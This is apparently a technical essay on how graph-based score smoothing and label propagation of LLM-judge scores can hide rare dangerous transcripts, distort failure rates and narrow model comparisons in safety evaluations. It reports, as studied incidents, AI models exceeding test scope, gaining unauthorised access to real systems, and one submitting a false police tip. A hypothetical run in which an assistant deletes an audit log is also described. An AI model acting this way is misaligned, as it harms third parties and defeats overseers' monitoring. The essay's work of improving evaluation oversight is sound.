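Pukdee and colleagues tested propagation on labels from simple hand-written rules, such as a rule that looks for certain words. They used four tasks with two classes each and gave the program 100 human labels per task. An existing tool, Snorkel MeTaL, combined the rules' outputs into one label per item. The researchers trained one classifier on these labels and another on the same labels after propagation, then measured each one's accuracy on new items.

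| Task | Without propagation | With propagation |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube comments | 87.44% | 88.32% |
| Text messages | 96.24% | 96.80% |
| Basketball images | 82.08% | 83.13% |
| CDR (biomedical text) | 68.03% | 67.61% |

Propagation helped a little on three tasks and hurt a little on the fourth. None of the differences is large compared with the variation between the five repeats of each experiment, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

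These figures also describe the trained classifiers, not the labels. A safety team would use the smoothed scores directly, so the accuracy of the labels is more relevant. That accuracy barely changed, going from 75.96% to 76.02% on YouTube comments and from 70.40% to 70.75% on text messages, and staying at 70.64% on CDR.

Propagation may have had so little effect because of how the graphs were connected. Starting from the 100 human labels, ordinary propagation could reach only 12% of the YouTube items and less than 2% of the CDR items. The graphs were probably split into many small pieces, so most labels would have had few neighbours that could change them. An evaluation with many repeated runs would have much denser groups, so both the benefits and the damage could be larger.

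On YouTube comments, weighting each rule by its estimated reliability improved label accuracy much more than smoothing did. In Pukdee and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose to 84.03% with one way of estimating reliability and to 89.52% with another. On the other two tasks, the gains were at most about two points. A safety team with 100 human labels might therefore learn more by using them to find out where its judge is reliable than by propagating them over a graph.

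The researchers also balanced the data so that both classes were equally common. This makes accuracy easier to interpret, but it means the experiment can't show what propagation does when one item in a hundred is dangerous and its neighbours are harmless.

### Mild smoothing when evidence is thin

*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) smoothed scores for phrases that express confidence or doubt, and found that the strength of the smoothing had to be about right. It based each phrase's score on how often a model's answers containing that phrase were correct. Some phrases were too rare for a stable estimate, so it added a penalty for differences between the scores of similar phrases, using the same squared form as score smoothing.

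The resulting numbers predicted answers' correctness best at one intermediate smoothing strength, and worse with either more or less smoothing. This supports using a little smoothing where the evidence is weak. The method's larger gains can't count as evidence for smoothing, because the comparison was with a table of numbers that people had assigned to the phrases, so the gains include everything the method learned from the model's own answers. On a set of school maths problems, for instance, the method raised GPT-4o's result from 0.41 to about 0.6, on a measure where 0.5 is chance.

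The graph in this study measures the similarity of two phrases by the three-character sequences they share. "Likely" and "unlikely" share four of their six distinct sequences, while "likely" and "probable" share none. The penalty therefore pulls opposites together and does nothing for some synonyms, which may be one reason why stronger smoothing did harm. Text embeddings are more sophisticated, but Cao's tests of negation showed that they can produce the same kind of error.

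Common phrases have an advantage over transcripts because they appear in many answers, and this evidence can outweigh the influence of their neighbours. A transcript usually has only one raw score, and ordinary smoothing gives that score the same weight whether the judge was nearly certain or almost undecided.

### Copying verdicts to near-duplicates

The largest application is at Google. Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, describe a system that looks for nudity and other sexual content in image advertisements. Having an LLM review every image would cost too much, so the system works in four steps:

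1. It selects candidates that resemble known violations, come from accounts with earlier violations or score highly on older models.
2. It drops duplicates, inactive images and images that already have a label, then takes a varied sample of the rest.
3. An LLM answers a yes-or-no question about each remaining image.
4. The system gives the same answer to other images that are close enough to count as near-duplicates.

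In one run, the system started with 400 million images from the previous 30 days and sent about 400,000 to the LLM. Copying the LLM's answers to near-duplicates doubled the number of ads labelled as violations. The system labelled about twice as many images as an earlier model that didn't use an LLM. It also had higher precision, meaning a larger share of the images it labelled as violations really were. The researchers say it helped remove more than 15% of the views of image ads that broke this policy.

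This is good evidence that copying verdicts to near-duplicates can let LLM reviews cover many more images, but it isn't evidence for smoothing. The system labels images that the LLM hasn't reviewed, so it has no second verdict to weigh against the first. If the LLM finds a violation in one image, the system copies that finding at full strength to every near-duplicate, while smoothing would weaken it whenever the neighbours had low scores. Copying suits a company that wants to find every version of a banned image. In a safety evaluation, copying "unsafe" verdicts would tend to produce too many alarms.

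Qiao and colleagues report neither the system's precision nor a separate error rate for the copied labels. Copying doubled the number of positive labels, so about half of them are copies. An overall precision of 90%, for example, could therefore mean 98% for images the LLM had read and 82% for the copies. Measuring each would require reviewing a sample of both groups. The researchers report that the results depended strongly on the similarity measure, and that embeddings combining different types of data, such as images and text, worked better than embeddings of a single type.

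Both the LLM's labels and the copied ones also help choose the candidates for the next round. A wrong copied label does little harm at this stage because the LLM reviews new candidates before they get a label, so the error mainly wastes a review. A mistake by the LLM can do more damage because the system stores some of the images it has labelled and compares new ones with them. One wrong verdict can therefore keep producing wrong labels as new copies arrive.

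Meta's image banks have caused this problem. In the Colombian police cartoon case, which the Oversight Board decided in 2022, Meta reversed about 210 removals after users appealed. The total number of wrong removals was probably higher, since many people don't appeal. We can't estimate the bank's overall error rate from these appeals, because they all concern one image that should never have been in it.

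Restoring those posts didn't correct the bank. An incorrect anchor in a similarity graph would cause the same problem. If a team corrected the scores around it one at a time but not the anchor, the next round of smoothing would pull those scores back towards the wrong value.

Meta's mistake became known because the people affected could complain. If a reviewer wrongly marked one dangerous transcript as safe and propagation lowered the scores of hundreds like it, there would be no user to appeal. The team would see only a group of transcripts with consistently low scores.

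## How does smoothing hide a dangerous transcript?

Smoothing can hide a dangerous transcript even when the judge scored it correctly and no anchor is wrong. Suppose a team runs the disk-space test ten times. In nine runs the assistant deletes only temporary files, and the judge gives each a 1. In the tenth it also deletes the audit log, and the judge gives that run a 9. The transcripts are so alike that the similarity graph links every pair with a weight of 1. Suppose also that λ is 0.5.

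The mean raw score is 1.8. By the group formula derived earlier, smoothing divides each score's distance from the mean by 1 + λn, which is 6 here:

dangerous run: 1.8 + 7.2/6 = 3.0

other runs: 1.8 − 0.8/6 = 1.67

The mean is still 1.8, but no score now reaches the alarm threshold of 5, so the only alarm, which was correct, has disappeared. Smoothing moved 6 points from the dangerous run to the nine harmless runs, which gained two-thirds of a point each. Even so, the objective that smoothing minimises fell from 288 to 48, so a large drop in the objective does not show that the scores have improved.

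The dangerous run still has the highest score of the ten, because smoothing never changes the order within such a group. But it can change the order across the whole evaluation. If ten runs of another test all have a raw score of 4, smoothing leaves them at 4 because they already agree. A reviewer who starts with the highest smoothed scores would read all ten before the run that deleted the log.

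### More repeats, fewer alarms

If one run scores h points above n − 1 identical others, the group formula leaves it above their raw score by

h(1 + λ) / (1 + λn)

The number of runs appears only in the denominator, so each extra harmless run lowers the dangerous run's smoothed score further. The table shows this for one run scored 9 among runs scored 1.

| Runs | Dangerous run at λ = 0.5 | Other runs at λ = 0.5 | Largest λ that keeps the alarm |
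|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.43 | 2.14 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 1.67 | 0.125 |
| 50 | 1.46 | 1.15 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 1.24 | 1.08 | 0.010 |

Teams repeat tests largely to catch rare failures. If a model fails in 1% of runs, ten runs have about a 10% chance of including a failure, and a hundred runs have a 63% chance. But adding runs also makes smoothing hide a single failure more, and with a hundred runs it erases the failure almost completely. If scores are rounded to whole numbers, all hundred transcripts would get a 1.

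Smoothing can hide even common failures. If k of the n runs score 9 and the rest score 1, the high scores survive smoothing only when λ(n − 2k) is at most 1. At λ = 0.5, this requires at least four dangerous runs out of ten, or 49 out of a hundred.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a recent test with a mixture of this kind. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. If a judge had given those nine runs a 9 and the other 34 a 1, and a graph had linked all 43 to each other, smoothing with λ = 0.5 would have lowered the nine to 2.96 and removed every alarm. Long agent runs differ more than the disk-space transcripts do, so a good graph might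 link the nine mainly to each other, which would keep their scores high.

If the team divided the link weights by the number of neighbours, the dangerous run would score 6.4 in a group of ten runs and 6.3 in a group of a hundred, and would still trigger the alarm. Smoothing would still leave less margin for a judge that notices the deletion but takes it less seriously. If the judge had given the run a 6, smoothing would lower it to 4.4 in a group of ten.

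### Frequencies on a graph

A low-pass filter keeps the slow changes in a signal and weakens the fast ones, much as a wall lets through the bass of a neighbour's music and muffles the treble. Smoothing does the same to scores on a graph, where a slow change builds up over many links and a fast change happens across a single link.

To make this exact, take a pattern of scores u that the graph Laplacian L only rescales:

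Lu = ωu

The number ω is the pattern's frequency. If the squares of the pattern's values add up to 1, then ω equals uᵀLu, the total disagreement between neighbours. A pattern with the same value everywhere has a frequency of 0. Any list of scores is a sum of such patterns, and since

(I + λL)u = (1 + λω)u

smoothing divides each pattern by 1 + λω. It leaves the constant pattern alone and shrinks the others more as their frequency rises.

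Suppose ten transcripts form a ring, each linked to the two beside it, and λ is 0.5. A wave that rises and falls once around the ring has a frequency of 0.38 and keeps 84% of its height after smoothing. A pattern that alternates between high and low has a frequency of 4 and keeps only 33%. A single 9 among nine 1s creates a spike that contains all the frequencies equally, so it loses much of its height and the 9 falls to 5.6. Five 9s side by side consist mostly of slow variation, so they fall only to between 7.3 and 8.8. Smoothing therefore lowers a 9 much more when its neighbours have low scores.

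When every transcript links to every other, scores can't vary slowly across the graph. Every pattern except the constant one has frequency n, so the group formula divides all differences by 1 + λn.

### What fraud detection shows

People who look for fraud on graphs have studied this problem for years, because an anomaly is usually a sharp local change. Tang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Graph Neural Networks for Anomaly Detection*, measured how much of a signal x lies at high frequencies with the ratio

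xᵀLx / xᵀx

For the ten raw scores in the disk-space test, the ratio is 6.4. After smoothing it is 0.47.

Tang and colleagues calculated this ratio on four real graphs in which between 3% and 15% of the nodes were known anomalies, such as fake reviews or accounts used for money laundering. Removing the anomalies lowered the ratio on all four, by 0.3% to 5.4% when averaged over the nodes' features. Removing the same number of random nodes changed it by at most 0.15%. The averages are small partly because most features have little to do with fraud. The ratio fell by 15.4% for the most affected feature in the review data.

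They then compared programs that learn to detect the anomalies from labelled examples. One ignores the graph. Another, a graph convolutional network, averages each node's data with its neighbours' data. A third, the researchers' own design, also keeps the higher frequencies. The table shows how often each would rank a random anomaly above a random normal node, where 50% is chance. Where the researchers tested two versions of their design, the table gives the better result.

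| Data | Ignores the graph | Averages neighbours | Keeps higher frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 66.5% | 56.5% | 90.5% |
| Amazon reviewers | 89.8% | 83.5% | 98.1% |
| Financial accounts | 87.2% | 64.4% | 94.4% |
| Social network accounts | 57.0% | 87.4% | 95.2% |

On three of the four graphs, averaging was worse than using no graph. On the social network it was far better, perhaps because fraudulent accounts there tend to befriend each other. So neighbours can provide useful evidence about an anomaly, but averaging is often a bad way to use it.

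These programs had many features per node and many labelled examples, so they could learn to compensate for some of the averaging. Score smoothing is more vulnerable because it has only one number per transcript and learns nothing. Tang and colleagues also point out that fraudsters can look less suspicious by connecting to many honest accounts. In a safety evaluation, this happens without anyone planning it, because repeated runs produce harmless transcripts that are connected to the dangerous one.

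More recent work agrees about the danger. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, calls the averaging in standard graph networks "not merely unhelpful but actively wrong" for detecting anomalies. *Detect by Yourself* (2026) uses the gap between a node and the average of its neighbours as evidence that the node is anomalous. For the run that deleted the log, smoothing reduces this gap from 8 points to 1.33, which leaves a reviewer with less evidence that the run is anomalous.

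Not every anomaly is a sharp change, though. *Modeling Spectral Energy Shifts in Spatio-Temporal Graph Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that anomalies resembling the average of their neighbours shift a signal towards low frequencies instead. In a safety evaluation, the equivalent is a dangerous run that the judge mistakenly scores 1, like the harmless runs around it. Smoothing makes little difference here because the judge had already missed the run, and a search for sharp changes in the raw scores wouldn't find it either.

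### Over-smoothing

Graph neural networks often average neighbours many times. This can make the nodes so alike that the network can no longer distinguish them, a problem called over-smoothing. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that taking the mean or sum of the neighbours causes over-smoothing sooner than taking the maximum.

*Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) relates over-smoothing to Dirichlet energy, which, with the ordinary Laplacian, is the same fᵀLf that score smoothing penalises. Over-smoothing occurs as this energy approaches zero. In the disk-space test, smoothing reduces the energy from 576 to 16, and a second smoothing would reduce it to 0.44. *Graph Neural Network with One-side Edge Sampling for Fraud Detection* (2026) warns that over-smoothing destroys important information, and tries to delay it by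 training on a graph with some links removed.

Researchers disagree about how much averaging contributes to over-smoothing in neural networks. *The Oversmoothing Fallacy* (2025) argues that its contribution is marginal and that deep networks can over-smooth without it. That may be true of deep networks, which also transform their data between rounds of averaging. Score smoothing has no such transformations, so averaging causes all of its losses. It also keeps using the raw scores, which prevents the final scores from becoming identical at any finite λ, but in the group of 100 runs they are all within 0.16 points of each other.

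### Isolated high-risk areas on disease maps

Researchers in disease mapping have measured what smoothing does to isolated cases. Small areas have few cases of any one disease, so their raw rates vary widely by chance. To reduce this noise, statisticians pull each area's estimated risk towards its neighbours' risks. A safety team might smooth a judge's scores for much the same reason.

In *Interpreting Posterior Relative Risk Estimates in Disease-Mapping Studies*, Richardson, Thomson and colleagues (2004) simulated disease cases in the 532 wards of Yorkshire, so they knew which wards had a raised risk. These were five isolated wards in some simulations and four adjacent wards in others. The researchers repeated each simulation 100 times and smoothed the results with a widely used model that estimates from the data how strong the smoothing should be.

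The model was very good at removing noise. In one set of simulations, the raw estimates for normal wards ranged from 0 to 11 times the expected rate, and nearly all the smoothed estimates were between 0.9 and 1.1. But the model also hid much of the real increase in risk. When an isolated ward had three times the normal risk and about 5.4 expected cases, its smoothed estimate averaged only 1.31.

The researchers flagged a ward if the model gave at least an 80% probability that its risk was above normal, so flagging depended on the model's uncertainty as well as its estimates. The table compares an isolated ward with a cluster of wards that had about the same number of expected cases.

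| True risk | Expected cases per ward | Isolated ward flagged | Clustered wards flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times normal | 5.4 | 8% | 18% |
| 1.5 times normal | about 21.5 | 22% | 53% |
| 2 times normal | 5.4 | 30% | 42% |
| 2 times normal | about 21.5 | 76% | 97% |
| 3 times normal | 5.4 | 74% | 95% |
| 3 times normal | about 21.5 | 100% | 100% |

The model flagged isolated wards less often in every row except the last, where the evidence was overwhelming. It wrongly flagged 3% to 10% of normal wards in these two kinds of simulation.

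Some of the misses are due to small numbers, which would trouble any method, but smoothing seems to account for many of them. The model flagged the isolated ward with double the normal risk and 5.4 expected cases 30% of the time, and it flagged 10% of normal wards in the same simulation. A rule that ignored the neighbours and flagged every ward of this size with at least nine cases would also flag about 10% of the normal ones, but it would catch 74% of those with double the risk. The comparison is rough, because the model's false-alarm rate may have been lower for wards of this size. But even a rule that required ten cases, which would halve the false alarms, would catch 63%.

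Applying a fixed threshold to the smoothed estimates would have been worse than the 80% rule. An isolated triple-risk ward with 5.4 expected cases had an average estimate of 1.31, far below 2, the midpoint between normal and triple risk. The 80% rule still caught that ward 74% of the time. A safety team that checks whether smoothed scores reach 5 is using a fixed threshold, the weaker approach.

Richardson and colleagues tried two other models. One was meant to tolerate sudden jumps between neighbours, and it performed about the same as the standard model. The other sorts wards into groups with different levels of risk, and it preserved high risk well when the evidence was strong. For an isolated ward with triple the risk and about 21.5 expected cases, its average estimate was 2.91, compared with 1.86 from the standard model. When the ward had double the risk and 5.4 expected cases, the estimate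 was 1.03, almost exactly normal. A transcript with a single raw score is probably closer to that second ward, since one reading by a judge is weak evidence.

The percentages don't apply to safety evaluations, because geography determines a ward's neighbours and these models are more elaborate than score smoothing. But in safety evaluations too, an isolated problem should need much stronger evidence to survive smoothing than the same problem in a cluster.

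Richardson and colleagues welcome the models' caution because they want to avoid false alarms. That is reasonable for a disease map, where a false alarm could frighten a whole neighbourhood. They also note that the two kinds of error need not be weighted equally. In a safety evaluation, a false alarm usually means a few minutes of reading for somebody.

### When most lone alarms are false

If most isolated flags are the judge's mistakes, removing them all makes the scores more accurate, even though it also removes the correct ones. Suppose 20 of 10,000 transcripts are dangerous. The judge flags 18 of the dangerous ones and 200 of the harmless ones, and every flagged transcript has only unflagged neighbours. If smoothing removes all 218 flags, accuracy rises from 97.98% to 99.80%.

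But accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed failure as equally bad, even though one can cost much more than the other. Suppose having a person check a flagged transcript costs $10, and the check always gives the right answer.

| | Raw scores | Smoothed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts to check | 218 | 0 |
| Cost of checking | $2,180 | $0 |
| Dangerous transcripts missed | 2 | 20 |

Checking the raw alarms finds 18 dangerous transcripts for $2,180, or about $121 each. Smoothing is therefore cheaper only if missing a dangerous transcript costs less than $121. Missing one in which an assistant deletes a customer's audit log could easily cost thousands of times as much.

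More generally, a flag is worth checking if

p × C > r

where p is the probability that the flag is correct, C is the cost of missing a real failure and r is the cost of a check. In this example p is about 8%. If a miss costs $100,000 and a check costs $10, a flag is worth checking even when it has only a one in 10,000 chance of being correct. The question of whether a lone flag is more likely right than wrong, which is what decides accuracy, hardly matters at such costs.

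The calculation leaves out one advantage of having fewer alarms. Reviewers who have just dismissed 200 false alarms may not read the next transcript carefully, so each false alarm slightly raises the chance that they will overlook a real failure. But smoothing is a poor way for a team with too many alarms to set priorities, because it puts isolated failures at the bottom of the list.

When the stakes are high, developers sometimes review flags that are very unlikely to be serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that followed the discovery of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents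 and no others of similar or greater severity, or one incident per 2.3 million reviews. Most of the flags weren't mistakes like a judge's false alarms, because the scan was looking for internet access, which is often harmless. Still, a rule that dropped every flag more likely to be harmless than serious would have dropped all 9.2 million, including those that led to the four incidents.

### A false tip to the police

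One case shows how much a single run can matter. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, 2026, one page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in a form there, indicating that it might know something about one of the killings.

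This case is relevant because such a run could look ordinary in a collection of transcripts, though nothing suggests that score smoothing played any part in it. Filling in a form on a police site takes much the same steps as filling in a shop's contact form. The main difference is who receives the form, so a similarity graph could easily link the two transcripts.

The harm turned out to be small. The police found the tip marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and reports that the known cases had minimal real-world impact. But the company did not control the spam filter, and without it the tip might have taken up detectives' time or given a grieving family false hope.

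Even an accurate average score for the whole set of web tasks would not have been enough to correct this, because someone had to identify the individual run before Anthropic could warn the police. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned them on October 7, 81 days after the model submitted the form.

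## What does smoothing do to failure rates and comparisons between models?

Developers often need a figure for a whole evaluation, such as an average score, a failure rate or the difference between two versions of a model. Smoothing normally doesn't change the overall average, but it can badly distort the failure rate. It also shrinks the difference between two models if the graph links their transcripts.

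Smoothing doesn't change the average score if there are no anchors and each link has the same weight in both directions, because each link then raises one score by as much as it lowers the other.

The failure rate is the share of transcripts that reach the alarm threshold, and smoothing can move many transcripts across that threshold. Suppose seven of ten linked transcripts score 9 and three score 1. The mean is 6.6, and with λ = 0.5 the 9s become 7.0 and the 1s become 5.67. All ten now reach the threshold, so the failure rate rises from 70% to 100%. If instead three transcripts score 9 and seven score 1, the 9s become 4.33 and the 1s become 3.0, and the failure rate falls from 30% to 0%.

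These errors don't cancel out over a whole evaluation. Suppose a perfect judge gives every failure a 9 and every other run a 1, and the team runs each of many tests ten times. With λ = 0.5, a group with three or fewer failures drops to 0%, a group with four or five keeps its correct rate, and a group with six or more rises to 100%. If the model is equally likely to fail in every run, the expected results are:

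| True failure rate | Failure rate after smoothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 5.5% |
| 30% | 18% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 70% | 92% |

A new version that halved the failure rate from 20% to 10% would appear to have cut it tenfold.

The smoothed failure rate also depends on the number of repeats. If two models each fail in 40% of runs, smoothing leaves the rate at 40% for a group of ten runs with four failures. It lowers the rate to 0% for a group of fifty with twenty failures, so the model tested more often would look perfectly safe.

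### Better scores can give a worse failure rate

Smoothing can distort the failure rate even when it makes individual scores more accurate. Suppose the correct scores in a very large group follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the judge's errors are independent with the same standard deviation. By the formula for choosing λ, the best smoothing halves each score's distance from the mean. The correct share of transcripts at or above 5 is 15.9%. The share is 24.0% in the raw scores, because the judge's errors spread them out, and 7.9% in the smoothed scores, because they are too close together.

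*Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) explains that applying a non-linear function to the best estimate of a quantity may not give the best estimate of the function's value. This problem affects the share of scores above a threshold, which is a non-linear function of the scores, but not their average, which is linear.

School testing faces the same problem. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) estimates results for groups of students from "plausible values" instead of individual scores, according to NAEP's *Using Population-Structure Model Parameters to Create Plausible Values*. Plausible values are several random draws from the range of abilities a student might have. In the example above, drawing scores at random around each smoothed score, with a variance of 2, would restore the correct share of 15.9%.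 But this requires a good estimate of the judge's error, and the draws are useless for deciding which transcripts to read.

### When a real difference disappears

Suppose a team runs a test ten times on each of two versions of a model. The old version scores 2 every time and the new one scores 4, which is worse. If the graph links all twenty transcripts to each other and λ is 0.5, the scores become 2.91 and 3.09, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.18.

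If each transcript has links to the other model with a total weight of c, the update formula gives

new gap = old gap / (1 + 2λc)

Here c is 10, so smoothing divides the gap by 11. Links between transcripts from the same model don't affect the gap between the two models' averages. Even linking each transcript to a single counterpart from the other model, with a weight of 1, would halve the gap.

Smoothing can hide a serious regression. If the new version scored 7 every time, all ten of its transcripts would trigger the alarm before smoothing. After smoothing, the old version would score 4.27 and the new one 4.73, and neither would trigger any alarms. If the new version scored 9 every time, the smoothed scores would be 5.18 for the old version and 5.82 for the new one, and both would appear to fail every time.

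A team should therefore remove every link between the groups it wants to compare, including indirect paths through a third group. Each model then keeps its own average score, so the difference between the averages doesn't change. The same applies when comparing languages, or a model with and without a safeguard. Even without these links, smoothing can distort each model's failure rate.

The rule limits how much smoothing can reduce the judge's errors. If a team has two runs from each of two models and the errors are independent, averaging all four scores would halve the typical error, but averaging only the two from each model reduces it by about 29%. The rule also leaves some inconsistencies in place. For example, both models might refuse a request in the same words, but one could get a 1 and the other a 4.

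Pairing recovers some of the lost precision without shrinking the gap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference in their scores on each one. The variance of that difference is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, testing both models on the same questions halves the variance of the estimated difference between them, compared with using separate sets of questions. This pairing helps because some questions are harder than others for both models.

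### Standard errors that are too small

A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that unlimited testing would give. For an average of n independent scores, it is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n. Smoothing reduces the standard deviation, so this formula gives a smaller standard error even though the team has learned nothing new.

In the group with seven 9s and three 1s, the usual standard error formula gives 1.22 for the raw scores and 0.20 for the smoothed ones. The average stays at 6.6, but the 95% interval narrows from about 4.2–9.0 to 6.2–7.0. The formula is wrong for the smoothed scores because it assumes independent scores, and each smoothed score contains part of the other nine.

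Raw scores from related transcripts often aren't independent either, since a test that provokes one failure tends to provoke others. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that treats each set of related questions as a unit. If sᵢ꜀ is score i in cluster c and s̄ is the overall average, the formula is

SE = (1/n) √( Σ꜀ ( Σᵢ (sᵢ꜀ − s̄) )² )

The inner sum adds up the deviations within a cluster before squaring, so the standard error grows if they mostly have the same sign, while unrelated deviations tend to cancel. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and nearly twice the ordinary one on MGSM, which asks the same maths questions in many languages.

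The clustered standard error depends only on each cluster's total, and smoothing without anchors preserves those totals if the graph has no links between clusters. Suppose an evaluation has 100 tests with ten runs each. Half the tests have seven 9s and three 1s, and the other half have three 9s and seven 1s. The clustered standard error of the average is 0.16 both before and after smoothing. The ordinary formula gives 0.13 for the raw scores and 0.05 for the smoothed ones.

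If the graph links different tests, those tests no longer form separate clusters. If it connects all of them, there is only one cluster, and the formula gives a standard error of zero. It is safer to calculate the clustered standard error from the raw scores, with one cluster per test, because the raw and smoothed scores have the same average.

*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that makes this easier by calculating clustered errors and paired comparisons for language model evaluations. But the method needs a reasonable number of clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 maths problems from a collection built from templates. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. With ten templates,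 ordinary 95% intervals contained the correct value 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, which is similar to using clustered standard errors, raised this only to 85%.

Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation within templates from earlier data and widening the intervals to match. A team with few tests could do the same using past evaluations.

Similarity between transcripts can also help measure uncertainty without changing any scores. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped attack prompts by their embeddings and estimated one success rate per group. They found counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by 1.3 to 5.6 times. But their method assumes all prompts in a group have the same success rate, so it could hide an unusually effective prompt.

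Clustered standard errors don't account for the judge's own bias. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges score 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall leniency accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Neither adding transcripts nor smoothing one judge's scores would reduce that part of the variance.

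### Forecasts of rare behaviour

Some estimates depend almost entirely on the highest scores, which smoothing tends to reduce most. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict failures that are too rare to appear in an ordinary evaluation. They start by estimating, for each query, the probability p that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They then convert it to a score:

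ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For many distributions, the highest values of ψ rise by about the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment. They used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the real value.

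Smoothing could ruin such a forecast by removing rare high scores. Suppose a team uses an LLM judge to find harmful replies, and one in 100 replies to a query is harmful. If the graph links all 100 replies, smoothing can erase the one high score, as it did in the disk-space test. The estimate of p then falls from 1% to zero and ψ becomes minus infinity, so the query can't be used to fit the line.

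The team might instead smooth the probabilities of similar queries. Suppose the query at the top 1% has a p of 0.01%, and the one at the top 0.1% has a p of 0.1%. Extending a line through these two points gives a predicted p of about 5.4% for the worst query in a million. If smoothing lowers only the second probability, from 0.1% to 0.05%, the prediction falls to 1.4%.

Halving one input has a much larger effect on frequency, making queries that produce the behaviour at least 5% of the time look almost 90 times rarer. The original line implies that about one query in 800,000 does so, while the smoothed line implies about one in 70 million.

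Jones and colleagues saw a similar effect when they compared their method, which fits a line through the top ten scores, with one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The bell curve underestimated the worst query's probability 72% of the time. Its estimates of how often queries pass a given danger level were typically wrong by a factor of 2,000 or more, compared with a factor of about six or seven for the line.

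Other methods avoid extrapolation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which commonly produces harmful ones, and reweights them to estimate how often the original model would produce harmful replies. An LLM judge's scores could be useful here too, but the estimate depends on distinguishing harmful from harmless replies, and smoothing would blur that distinction.

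### Correcting the rate and leaving the scores alone

A team that mainly wants an accurate failure rate can have people check a random sample and use it to correct the total. Prediction-powered inference does this by measuring how far the judge's rate differs from the human rate in the sample, then subtracting the difference from the judge's rate on the remaining transcripts. In the notation of Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the estimate is

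θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σⱼ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

Here p̂ is the share of unchecked transcripts that the judge flags, and m is the size of the human-checked sample. Ŷⱼ and Yⱼ are the judge's and the human's verdicts on transcript j, where 1 means unsafe and 0 means safe.

Suppose the judge flags 6.4% of 10,000 transcripts. People check another 500, chosen at random, and find 25 (5%) unsafe. The judge flags 30 (6%) of the same 500, 20 of them correctly. Subtracting the judge's 1-point excess from 6.4% gives a corrected estimate of 5.4%, with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. The 500 human labels alone would give 5%, with a standard error of about 1.0 point. The improvement is modest because the judge makes 15 mistakes in the sample, which is a lot when only 25 transcripts are unsafe. A refined version of this method, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

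The method can correct the average bias of smoothed scores too, but only if the human labels aren't also used as anchors. If they are, every checked score will match its human label, and the measured difference will be zero however wrong the other scores are. Smoothing can also remove the information that makes the judge useful. If it pushes every transcript over the threshold, the corrected failure rate is just the rate given by the human labels in the sample.

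A developer may only need to know whether the failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this. It uses a human-labelled sample to estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless transcripts it flags. If the failure rate were exactly at the limit α, the judge would flag a share of

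α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

The model passes only if the judge's actual share is below α′ by a margin that allows for chance and for uncertainty about the judge.

Suppose the limit is 5% and the model fails in 3% of runs. The judge catches 90% of failures and flags 5% of harmless runs. It scores 10,000 transcripts, and people label 500. The judge would flag 9.25% of runs from a model exactly at the limit (α′), and the margin lowers the cutoff to about 7.5%. It would flag about 7.5% of this model's transcripts too, so the model would pass only about half the time, even though it is acceptable. A test using just the 500 human labels would pass it about 70% of the time. If the judge flagged only 1% of harmless runs, the judge-based test would pass the model almost 90% of the time.

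In Feng and colleagues' experiments on toxic comments and chatbot replies, prediction-powered methods usually passed acceptable models more often than their own test did, but their test has the advantage of showing what kind of mistake the judge makes. Statistical models of judge bias, such as the one in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), go further and adjust individual ratings.

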